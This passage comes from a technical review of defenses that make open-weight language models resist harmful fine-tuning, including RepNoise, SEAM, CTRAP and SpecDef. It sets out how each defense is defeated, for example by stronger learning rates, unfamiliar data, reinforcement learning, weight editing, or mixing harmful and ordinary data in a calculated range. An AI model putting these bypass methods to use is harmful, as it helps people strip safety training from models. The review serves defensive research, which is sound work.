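Rosati and colleagues give a more formal argument using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to their theorem, training is least likely to reach a harmful model when it starts from the weights that minimize the mutual information between a text and its activations. The proof uses a simplified model of training that omits randomness and a term for how gradients spread out along the path. The researchers acknowledge that the gradient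 term might matter a great deal.

There is also a gap between the theorem and the loss. For activations to contain no information about a text, they must have the same distribution whichever text the model processes. MMD only measures whether a batch of activations, taken as a whole, looks like noise. A network could still assign each harmful answer its own random-looking vector, and later layers could learn to decode those vectors, much as a key decodes an encrypted message that looks like noise. RepNoise also pushes what each layer computes toward noise before the model adds it to a running sum from earlier layers, and the loss does not directly push the sum itself toward noise.

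### Results on familiar data

The main experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat. Adding the defense took one pass through 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, the collection of harmful questions and answers described earlier, and just under two hours on four A40 GPUs. The attacks fine-tuned the model for one pass on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers, at three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.00008. A classifier trained on BeaverTails then rated the model's answers to unseen questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The ranges below cover the three learning rates.

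| Starting model | Before attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Gradient ascent and harmless training, no noise | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random weights, no pretraining | 0.00 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.82–0.86 |

RepNoise resisted all six attacks, and the noise term appears to have been necessary (second row). A network trained only on 10,000 harmful answers scored higher than the attacked Llama (last row), which is a reason for caution about the measure.

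These are best-case figures, because the defender trained on the same examples that the attacker used. But scores also stayed low without that overlap. When Rosati and colleagues withheld one of five categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, from the defender's training data and then attacked with 1,000 examples from that category, the score stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for undefended models. In a second domain, continuing toxic text, the defended model scored at most 0.07 after attacks with 351 examples, while the undefended model scored as much as 0.74.

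The model seemed to lose little utility on standard exams. Its MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and none of the seven benchmark scores fell by more than two points. The drop was larger on a test of exaggerated caution, which uses safe questions that superficially look dangerous. The share that the model answered in full fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because it began to mix answers with refusals.

The defended model could still learn five harmless tasks that involve turning ordinary sentences into structured data, scoring within 0.01 of the undefended model on a measure of word overlap. Rosati and colleagues then attacked these fine-tuned models with 1,000 harmful examples. Harmfulness stayed below 0.1 after four of the tasks but reached 0.27 after the fifth, a set of Dutch and English news texts. They took this as a sign that further harmless training might undo the defense.

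### Stronger training and unfamiliar data

Rosati and colleagues reported two ways to defeat their method, both easy for an attacker. Training on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.0003, nearly four times the highest rate in the main tests, raised harmfulness to 0.74. A second pass through the same data at the highest of the main rates also defeated the method.

The defense was also hard to set up. Changing the random seed, doubling the defense's learning rate or giving it a second pass through its data each produced a model that the strongest main attack could break, with scores between 0.74 and 0.78. The best setting set the two weights in the loss to 1 and 0.001, but the paper's equation applies the 0.001 to the ascent term, while its pseudocode applies it to the noise term. This inconsistency makes such a sensitive method harder to reproduce.

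A more basic limit is that the defense seems to protect only against roughly the kind of data the developer used to build it. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful questions similar to BeaverTails, but with different sources, formatting and some different categories. Training on 100 HEx-PHI examples for 25 passes raised the defended model's score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples raised it only to 0.06. When the researchers added 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defense, the HEx-PHI attack raised the score to no more than 0.01. A defense built from BeaverTails gave almost no protection against training on toxic text, and at the lowest learning rate the defended model became more toxic than the undefended one (0.63 against 0.40).

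A developer can respond by collecting more data, but Rosati and colleagues doubt that defenders will have samples that overlap much with attackers' samples.

### Removed, or only hidden

If RepNoise works by removing harmful information, versions that remove more of it should resist attacks better, but the paper's measurements do not show this. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether an answer is harmful. The probe was significantly less accurate on an early version of the defense, which used a weight of 4 instead of 0.001, than on the original model. Yet in the tests of different weights, the strongest main attack raised the harmfulness score of a model with a weight of 4 to 0.65. A weight of 0.001 limited the same attack to 0.12, although the probe's accuracy was on average only 0.003 lower than on the original model,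 a difference that could be due to chance.

A probe of this kind tests whether activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, not whether they contain the content of the answers, so these results cannot rule out that RepNoise removed some of that content. But they do undermine the claim that removal explains the resistance, as does an experiment in which the researchers dropped the ascent term and kept the noise. Noise alone apparently made harmful fine-tuning easier. Even the mildest attack brought harmfulness to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for a model with no defense.

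Qi, Wei and colleagues proposed a more direct test. If a model has truly lost some information, training it on data without that information should not bring it back. They fine-tuned the released RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They used two sets of examples, one that gave the assistant a new, obedient persona and one made up of ordinary instructions and answers.

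The original paper had already reported a milder version of this. After training on ten examples of an obedient persona, the RepNoise model rose from 1.03 to 3.4 on a five-point harmfulness scale, and the undefended model rose from 1.02 to 4.2. After training on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, the defended model reached 2.13 and the undefended one 1.68. Rosati and colleagues describe these results as a successful defense, but the defended model's harmfulness increased greatly in the first test and was higher than the undefended model's in the second.

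The evidence therefore suggests that RepNoise hid the harmful information rather than removing it. RepNoise made harmful answers hard to relearn from data like its own training set, but much of what the model needed to produce them was still there. A developer who wants the information to be absent can instead filter it out of the pretraining data.

### In what sense this is coupling

RepNoise ties the safeguard only to how the model processes harmful inputs. It makes the internal features that represent harmful answers less usable, so an attacker who restores compliance should also have to rebuild those features. The loss has no term that makes the model worse at mathematics or coding when someone removes the safeguard, and its harmless term is meant to preserve acceptable behavior, so an attacker who gets past RepNoise can expect to keep a generally capable model. Zloczower and colleagues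 therefore classify it as an anchoring defense.

Some attacked models did lose the ability to write coherently. In further tests on Llama-2-13b-chat and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, harmfulness scores after attack were often exactly zero, and Rosati and colleagues note that very low scores often reflected this loss of coherence. Asked whether one can steal corn from the roadside, an attacked Qwen model replied that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". This resembles self-destruction, but it was a side effect that the loss was not designed to produce. The paper gives sample outputs but no measurement of how much general ability was lost. An attacker might avoid the effect with gentler training.

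### Keeping refusals stable: Vaccine and Booster

Two other anchoring methods leave the harmful information in place and try to make refusals harder to disrupt. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces on its own safety-training examples, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. To prepare the model for such shifts, Vaccine uses two passes at each training step. The first finds the change to the activations, within a fixed size limit, that would most increase the loss on refusals, and the second trains the model to refuse despite that change. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) tests whether perturbing only some layers is enough, since perturbing all of them uses more memory. Vaccine is easier to apply than RepNoise because it needs no harmful answers to train on, but the model learns to withstand only shifts up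 to the chosen size.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, do use harmful answers, and return to simulating the attacker, though for a single step:

loss = f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − αg)]

Here f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers, and g is the gradient of h, scaled to length one. The bracketed term is how much one step of harmful training would lower h, and λ is its weight. RepNoise is meant to raise h, whereas Booster is meant to slow its fall. In the designers' experiments, the Booster model started with a fairly low harmful loss, but further training lowered it less than it lowered an ordinary model's.

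The designers of both methods had fine-tuning services in mind, where a customer's data contain some harmful examples among many harmless ones. Vaccine reduced the share of unsafe answers by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training, but by only 3.4 points when a fifth of the data was harmful. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 8.3% of the time with Booster, 28.3% with Vaccine and 33.7% with ordinary safety training. With 2,500 examples, only 250 of them harmful, the rate with Booster rose to 50.9%, still well below the 75.3% with ordinary safety training.

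## Designers' experiments: making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

Self-destruction defenses are designed to ruin a model that an attacker is trying to fine-tune, which RepNoise sometimes did by accident. Henderson and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing" with MLAC in 2022, but methods intended to ruin chat models in this way appeared only in 2025.

### What opposed gradients do to an attacker

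The most literal of these methods is SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. It depends on two gradients. The harmful gradient, h, lists how each weight affects the loss on harmful answers. The benign gradient, b, does the same for the loss on answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to h. With learning rate η, the effect of one such step on ordinary answers is, to first order,

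change in benign loss ≈ −η × |h| × |b| × cos(h, b)

Here |h| and |b| are the lengths of the gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine negative, so that a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss.

Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01. One step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.01 and raises the benign loss by about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the benign loss would rise by 0.8, which would cut the typical probability of the correct next token by more than half.

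But the formula is only a first-order approximation. The next term depends on the curvature of the benign loss and grows with the square of the step size. Each step also changes the gradients, and SEAM sets the cosine only at the weights the developer releases. The calculation therefore explains how the damage starts, but only experiments can show whether it continues.

The cosine also does not measure the gradients' lengths. A model that already predicts ordinary text well may have a short benign gradient. If |b| were 0.05 in the example, the same step would raise the benign loss by only 0.0004. So a strongly negative cosine does not guarantee much damage, even close to the released weights.

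### How SEAM trains the opposition

SEAM minimizes a sum of three terms:

loss = U + α × R + β × cos(h, b)

U is an unlearning term that falls as the loss on harmful answers rises. It acts at every layer and on a logarithmic scale, as the ascent term in RepNoise does. It forces an attacker to take more steps, and each extra step should do more damage. This gives SEAM an anchoring component as well. R is the loss on refusals to the same harmful questions. α is 1 and β is 0.01.

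The sum contains no loss on ordinary answers, which affect training only through the benign gradient. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved the model's usefulness better, and that without R, the model's performance fell to nearly random guessing.

The cosine term is hard to train. To lower the cosine, the developer has to know how each gradient changes as the weights change, and that information is in the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives. For a model with seven billion weights, each Hessian has about 49 quintillion entries. Let P and Q be the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses, h₁ and b₁ the two gradients scaled to length 1, and c their cosine. The exact gradient of the cosine is

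P(b₁ − c h₁) / |h| + Q(h₁ − c b₁) / |b|

The vector b₁ − c h₁ is the part of the benign direction that is at right angles to the harmful one. The formula never needs a whole Hessian, only its product with one vector, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate that product. For any vector v and a small number ε,

P v ≈ [h(θ + εv) − h(θ)] / ε

where θ stands for the weights. SEAM computes each gradient once at the current weights and once slightly to the side, four computations in all. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of the resulting estimate is at most

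(ε/2) × (p/|h| + q/|b|) + terms of order ε²

where p and q measure how fast P and Q change nearby. A smaller ε tightens this bound, but if ε is too small the computer subtracts two almost identical gradients and rounding errors take over. They used 0.001. At one millionth, or at 0.01 and above, either the model lost ability before any attack or the self-destructive effect weakened. The theorem is about how accurately the developer can train the defense. It puts no lower limit on the damage an attacker suffers.

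### SEAM under weak and strong attacks

The main experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The defense data were 4,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, with both harmful answers and refusals written by GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with answers from the Alpaca dataset. Training took 500 steps with batches of eight, or one pass through the data. The cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

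The defended model averaged 50.8% on four multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, compared with 51.6% for the original. Wang and colleagues then attacked both models with 1,000 new harmful examples from BeaverTails for 250 steps, varying the learning rate to make the attack weaker or stronger. They scored harmfulness with the same kind of classifier that Rosati and colleagues used. The table gives averages over 20 runs, in percent. Guessing would score about 25% on the exams.

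| Learning rate of attack | Harmfulness, no defense | Exams, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | Exams, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model kept refusing under the weaker attacks but became somewhat less capable. It collapsed under the two strongest, and in the sample outputs it answered a question about poisons with a long string of "the", "to", "can" and punctuation marks. The undefended model lost almost no capability under the same attacks, so the collapse came from the defense rather than from the attacks alone.

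The cosine term appears to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attacks left the exam scores largely unchanged. When they made its weight 100 times smaller, the attack at 0.0001 succeeded, raising harmfulness to 67.5% and leaving the exam average at 47.3%.

SEAM also resisted several variations of the attack. LoRA fine-tuning raised harmfulness to at most 8.6%, but the exam average stayed between 43.6% and 48.6%, so SEAM mostly blocked these attacks rather than damaging the model. Adding random noise to the gradients made little difference, and neither did adding the cosine to the attacker's loss with the sign reversed to try to undo SEAM's effect.

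Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its exam average exceeds 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama 2 compromised the model by this standard, but three other attacks in the paper did. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% harmfulness with an exam average of 35.5%, and one on Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% with 40.4%. The third was part of a test on unfamiliar data, in which the defense used seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and the attacker used the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness was 11.7% and the exam average 49.7%. These failures were small compared with those of the undefended models, which the same attacks brought to 78.0%, 77.4% and 27.1% harmfulness.

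The drop in exam scores from adding SEAM also varied by model. Qwen2.5-3B's average fell by 0.8 points, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 6.3 points, from 61.5% to 55.2%.

A collapsed model is apparently very hard to repair. Training it with fifty passes through 10,000 examples, whether ordinary, harmful or mixed, brought its exam average to no more than 25.8%. But an attacker does not need to repair it, because they still have the original download and can try a gentler attack on that.

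SEAM's defense also depends on the attacker fine-tuning the model. An existing technique that removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning, succeeded about as often on the SEAM model as on ordinary Llama 2.

### SDD: fluent answers to the wrong question

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler method in *SDD*, short for self-degraded defense. They trained a model to answer harmful questions with well-written text about something else. In their example, a request for help with cyberbullying a child gets a short biography of J. K. Rowling. The training set has 8,000 pairs, with harmful questions drawn evenly from 14 categories and answers drawn at random from two collections of good instruction data. A small language model compares each question with its answer, and any answer that is too closely related is replaced with another random draw. The model is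 then trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without a simulated attacker or second derivatives.

The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's previous answers to harmful questions less likely. If those answers are good general-purpose text, suppressing them should damage the ability to write such text. This second step is the weakest in the argument. Training on harmful answers makes the Rowling biography less likely as a reply to a question about bullying, but not necessarily as a reply to a question about Rowling. Harmful answers are also mostly fluent English, so training on them should do little to damage the model's ability to write it.

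Chen and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified model, a linear classifier that selects some features of its input. According to the theorem, harmful fine-tuning can reduce general accuracy in some settings where the original model uses more of the reliable features and fewer of the misleading ones than a model near the attacker's optimum. The theorem does not show that training on irrelevant answers puts a language model in such a setting.

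The measurements are more encouraging than the theory. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model's answers received the worst possible harm rating 50%, 80% and 80% of the time, while the SDD model's answers never did. As Chen and colleagues point out, that rate leaves out harmful answers with lower ratings. The SDD model's average rating after these attacks ranged from 1.57 to 2.57 on a five-point scale. It was already 2.14 before any attack, compared with 1.06 for the ordinary model, perhaps because the judge rates an irrelevant answer as worse than a refusal.

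Harmful fine-tuning lowered the SDD model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, and its score on OpenBookQA, a science exam, from 33.0% to 13.8%. These drops are consistent with self-destruction, but the comparison doesn't include an undefended model put through the same attack, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage SDD caused. Harsh fine-tuning can do this kind of damage to an undefended model, as Hossain and colleagues saw with Qwen3-8B.

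An SDD model that replies to a dangerous request with a biography is also a strange product. Chen and colleagues tried a variant that gives a fixed refusal before the irrelevant text. This variant refused explicitly more often than standard SDD and was about as resistant to attack.

### CTRAP: collapse after one simulated step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, start from the observation that a language model can relearn harmful behavior because it is good at learning in general. Their answer is to make the model forget everything. CTRAP uses the same one-step simulation as Booster:

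loss = A(w) + λ × C(w − αh)

A is the ordinary loss on refusals and helpful answers, w stands for the weights, and w − αh is the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. C is a collapse loss, computed on ordinary conversations. At each position in the text it takes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to one fixed word, "error", so C is lowest when the model always predicts "error". CTRAP trains the model so that the simulated step makes it useless, whereas Booster only trains it so that the step makes little progress. The first term keeps the released model useful.

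Like Vaccine and Booster, Yi and colleagues' defense was designed for fine-tuning services, so the attacker could choose the examples but not the learning rate, which was fixed at 0.00001. This attacker is weaker than someone with a private copy of the weights, who can choose both. The defense used 5,000 examples each of refusals, harmful answers and ordinary conversations, and took 2.8 times as long as standard safety training.

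After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Gemma2-9B gave harmful responses 11.3% of the time with CTRAP and 65.5% with standard safety training. When harmful examples made up a quarter of an otherwise harmless dataset, the rates were 3.3% and 28.4%. Averaged over both kinds of attack on Gemma2-9B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the rate was 4.0% with CTRAP, 17.5% with the best of the other defenses, and 25.1% with standard training. In one published sample, an attacked CTRAP model starts a sentence and then writes "error" repeatedly.

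The trap is sensitive to the size of the simulated step, α. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful rate was 2.2% with α at 0.1, but between 8.4% and 12.2% at the four other values tried, some smaller and some larger. Yi and colleagues write that the collapse loss rises sharply as the trap activates, but by their own formula it should fall as the model moves toward repeating "error". Their main results tables include harmfulness but not general ability, so the evidence that the model refuses or fails is stronger than the evidence for how far it collapses.

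### TokenBuncher and attacks by reinforcement learning

All of these defenses are designed for an attacker who trains the model on written harmful answers, but an attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, which needs only harmful questions. The model writes several answers to each question, a second model scores how harmful they are, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced the model's general ability less than training on written answers did, and that it got past SEAM. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 62–72% of StrongREJECT questions with SEAM and to 70–80% with no defense.

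Feng and colleagues' own method, TokenBuncher, trains the model to have very low entropy on harmful questions, so that it writes nearly the same refusal every time. Similar answers get the same score, which leaves the attacker with nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the entropy. To make an attack damage the model, TokenBuncher also adds a random pattern to the small probabilities of all the other tokens. An attacker who pushes probability away from the refusal amplifies that noise, and the model should start to write gibberish. Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, the defended models gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time. Attack questions in an unfamiliar style raised this to about 14%. The gradient bound protects the model only while entropy is low, and an attacker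 could first raise the entropy by training the model on written harmful answers, so Feng and colleagues suggest combining TokenBuncher with a defense such as SEAM.

### Disagreement about the utility cost

Feng and colleagues also measured how much each defense degrades the model before any attack, and found far more damage from SEAM and CTRAP than their designers had reported. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems, and the last column is the share of safe but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered.

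| Defense | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 | 98.4 |
| SEAM | 36.4 | 38.6 | 47.1 | 59.6 |
| CTRAP | 60.2 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 80.0 |
| TokenBuncher | 87.6 | 72.8 | 56.1 | 96.0 |

Wang and colleagues had found that SEAM lowered this model's exam average by only 2.6 points, and that on Llama 2 it reduced wrongful refusals of safe questions from 24% to 16%. The difference may come partly from the settings, since Feng and colleagues used each rival method's defaults, while Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each model. The tests also differ, and a multiple-choice exam can miss damage that appears when a model has to write out a long calculation. Feng and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, so their figures are not neutral, but a developer who wanted to use SEAM would have to repeat their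 measurements before trusting the smaller estimate of the damage.

### How long the link has to last

Zloczower and colleagues object that once the weights are public, nothing enforces a trained link between harmful and benign behavior. They found that SDD and CTRAP became less resistant in longer attacks, but they did not test SEAM.

The link between harmful fine-tuning and damage has to last until the model is too damaged to be worth having, and the attacker must not reach a useful harmful model before then. If the link broke after a few dozen steps, the model would lose a little ability early on, and the attacker would then carry on as with any other model. SEAM's unlearning term gives the damage more steps to build up, but it also lengthens the path over which the gradients have to stay opposed.

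The best evidence that these defences work comes from a slow attack. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM model on harmful data with a learning rate of one millionth, a twentieth of the lowest rate in the main tests. After 2,500 steps, its harmfulness was 6.3% and its exam average was 45.5%. After 12,500 steps, these were 9.9% and 39.2%. By 50,000 steps, 200 times as many as in the main attacks, the model had collapsed, with 0.0% and 25.7%. The damage kept growing throughout, so training slowly for longer was not enough to help this attacker.

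Wang and colleagues also plot the gradients, but the plots are weaker evidence. They show the second and third principal components, two directions along which the gradients vary a lot, with angles of more than 90 degrees between the harmful and benign groups. Two vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart in a two-dimensional projection but much closer in the full space, which has billions of dimensions. The plots also show models before an attack. Measuring the cosine between the gradients in the full space at intervals during an attack would test the explanation directly.

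### Mixing harmful and ordinary data

The slow attack used only harmful data, and an attacker does not have to do that. The earlier example shows what mixing can achieve. Let s be the share of harmful examples, and keep both gradients at length 1, the cosine at −0.8 and the learning rate at 0.01. To first order, one step changes the losses as follows:

change in harmful loss ≈ −0.01 × (1.8s − 0.8)

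change in benign loss ≈ −0.01 × (1 − 1.8s)

The harmful loss falls only if s is above 44%, because below that the ordinary data counteract the attack. The benign loss rises only if s is above 56%, where the attack damages the model. Between 44% and 56%, both losses fall slowly, each by 0.001 per step at 50%. Real gradients have unequal lengths and change during training, so the exact percentages mean little, but some such range should exist unless the gradients are exactly opposed (a cosine of −1).

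Wang and colleagues tested mixtures with up to 20% harmful data. At 20%, harmfulness reached 76.6% in the undefended model but only 9.5% in the SEAM model, whose exam average stayed at 50.8%. They say ability declines gradually as the share of harmful data grows, but these figures show no decline. The defense worked as an anchor, and its self-destructive part had no effect. In another test, they trained on harmful data and added the loss on ordinary data with a weight of up to 0.2, which corresponds to about 83% harmful data. Harmfulness was 9.4% and the exam average 44.6%. Both results fit the simple calculation but lie outside the range in which it predicts trouble. Mixtures closer to half and half, with longer training, would be a harder test. CTRAP's designers tested mixtures with no more than 25% harmful data.

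### Damage to harmless users

SEAM's opposed gradients could also damage models fine-tuned by users with no bad intentions. The damage depends only on the direction in which training moves the weights, so a harmless dataset could trigger it if its gradient resembled that of harmful data.

The designers found no sign of this in their tests on common tasks. After fine-tuning, the SEAM model scored 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 17.3% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the ordinary model. On exam questions grouped into mathematics and logic, medicine, and law and politics, it scored within 1.4 points of the ordinary model. After fine-tuning on each of three harmless tasks, CTRAP's average accuracy was within a point of standard training's. The SDD model's MMLU score rose from 47.0% to 49.1% after training on ordinary conversations, and TokenBuncher models learned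 arithmetic puzzles about as well as undefended ones.

Most of these datasets look nothing like BeaverTails, so they are easy cases. In the hardest test with harmless data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM model on 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but are not, with suitable answers. The model's exam average rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, its wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%, and it still refused 98% of truly unsafe questions. This is good evidence that alarming words in the question are not enough to trigger the damage.

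It leaves out users whose training data resembles the harmful data in its answers as well as its questions. A security company might train a model to explain how real attacks work, and a poison control center might train one on detailed toxicology. A research group might want a model that writes abusive messages as examples for a filter. The gradients from their data could point partly in the same direction as the harmful gradient. If they did, the SEAM experiments suggest that at a moderate learning rate the model would get a few points worse, which a user could easily blame on bad data or bad luck. These users could ask the developer for an undefended copy, but the developer would then have to decide whom to trust, which open release was supposed to make unnecessary.

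## Theory: how far training can be slowed, and the proved limit

All the defenses so far rest on experiments, so it is hard to say how they would do against an untested attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sought provable results in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They studied how far a developer can slow fine-tuning, measured by the number of training steps an attacker needs, without changing what the model does. They found a method that can make ordinary fine-tuning fail completely, but they also proved that an informed attacker can overcome it with moderate effort.

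### Curvature and the largest stable step

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss, or gradient, changes as the weights move. It varies by direction, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that SEAM has to approximate, describes it in every direction. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. For the Hessian, this is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

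High curvature limits the learning rate. If a step is too long, it overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher loss on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. If the highest curvature is L, plain gradient descent does best with a learning rate of about 1/L and diverges above 2/L.

A model with only two weights shows how a developer could use this. Its output is w₁ × w₂, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the target perfectly, and the top curvature of the loss there is w₁² + w₂².

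| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Top curvature | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | about 10,000 | about 0.0002 |

The two versions give the same output, but the largest stable learning rate is about 5,000 times smaller for the lopsided version than for the balanced one. If someone trains both at a learning rate of 0.5 to correct a small error, one step removes nearly all of the error in the balanced version but makes it about 5,000 times larger in the lopsided version.

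A smaller learning rate does not always mean slower training, though. At a rate of 0.0001, the lopsided version also corrects a small error in one step, because it only has to move in the steep direction. Training becomes slow when the weights also have to move in directions with ordinary curvature. Where the curvature is 1, a rate of 0.0001 needs about 10,000 steps to do what a rate close to 1 does in a few. Fine-tuning a language model probably requires movement in many such directions, but high curvature in one direction does not guarantee that it does.

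### From curvature to a number of steps

Classical results in optimization connect curvature to the number of steps. Let L now be an upper limit on the curvature everywhere, D the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and ε the error that the trainer will accept. For plain gradient descent to bring the slope down to ε, it is enough to take

(L × D)² / ε² steps.

Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible worst-case rate among methods that use only gradients. On a bowl-shaped loss, it gets within ε of the lowest value after

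√(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1 steps.

Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by about 100. Rosati and colleagues treat these numbers as the steps an attacker needs. Strictly, that many steps are enough for any loss with that L, and an attacker whose loss has a more convenient shape may need far fewer.

The formulas also leave out AdamW, the optimizer used in most of the paper's experiments, which adapts the step size for each weight. This adaptation can matter a lot. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) replaced the weights in the two-weight example with 64-by-64 matrices and kept the scaling factor of 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, converged at all three, though more slowly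 than without the scaling.

A developer could try to increase D instead of L, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and attempts to push the weights further away by gradient ascent have not worked well. The developer could also try to leave the model in a bad local minimum, from which gradient descent cannot escape. Such minima are rare in deep networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and some training methods can escape them anyway. Rosati and colleagues therefore concentrate on L.

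### How a weight matrix sets a floor under curvature

The Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute, so a developer needs to control its top curvature through something smaller. The main theorem shows that a single weight matrix can be enough. Take the block of the Hessian that describes how the weights of two layers interact. In common architectures, some of these blocks are products A × B × C, where B is the weight matrix of another layer, and A and C depend on the input and the rest of the network. A block never has a larger top singular value than the whole matrix, which leads to

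top curvature ≥ a × s × c × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here s is the largest singular value of the weight matrix B, and a and c are singular values of A and C. The cosines measure how closely the directions one matrix stretches line up with those of the next. If the other factors stay the same, multiplying s by 1,000 also multiplies the floor by 1,000. If either cosine is zero, the floor is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound.

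Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks small enough for them to compute every quantity in it. With s set to 1,000, the lower bound averaged 309 in a three-layer network whose top curvature averaged 580. In a small self-attention network, the averages were 261 and 1,400. The theorem covers only the curvature of the network's output. To extend it to the loss, the proof assumes that the model still fits the attacker's data badly, which is more plausible at the start of harmful fine-tuning than at the end.

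### SpecDef

Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) applies the theorem. It selects a few weight matrices, multiplies their largest singular values by a number α, and inserts a layer next to each matrix to cancel the effect on the output. This is the move from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) in the two-weight example. SpecDef needs no harmful data, simulated attacks or training, and treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds. The main language experiments changed the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

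Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth, because the updates are too small to have an effect. An α of around a million should push the largest stable rate below that threshold, leaving the attacker no rate that works. In the experiments, much smaller values of α were often enough.

SpecDef barely reduces a model's utility. With α at 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, scores on MMLU, WMDP and three other multiple-choice tests changed by at most one point in either direction, though the paper doesn't specify which model was tested. By comparison, TAR lowered MMLU scores by 12.6 points in the biosecurity domain.

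To test resistance, Rosati and colleagues trained each model until it scored 60% or diverged, meaning that its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. The score was accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for a model that had unlearned the subject, or the share of harmful answers after training on BeaverTails. They used five learning rates for Llama-3.1-8B and three for GPT-OSS-20B, with three runs at each.

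| Attack | Steps to 60% without SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 26–120 | All runs diverged at 4 of 5 rates | All runs diverged | All runs diverged |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 40–293 | Some runs diverged at every rate | All runs diverged at 1 of 5 rates | All runs diverged |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answers, LoRA | 193–580 | All runs diverged at 1 of 3 rates | All runs diverged | Not reported |

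At the highest α in each row, the models usually collapsed by the first check, after ten steps, at learning rates that are normal for fine-tuning. The theory might suggest that they would learn slowly instead.

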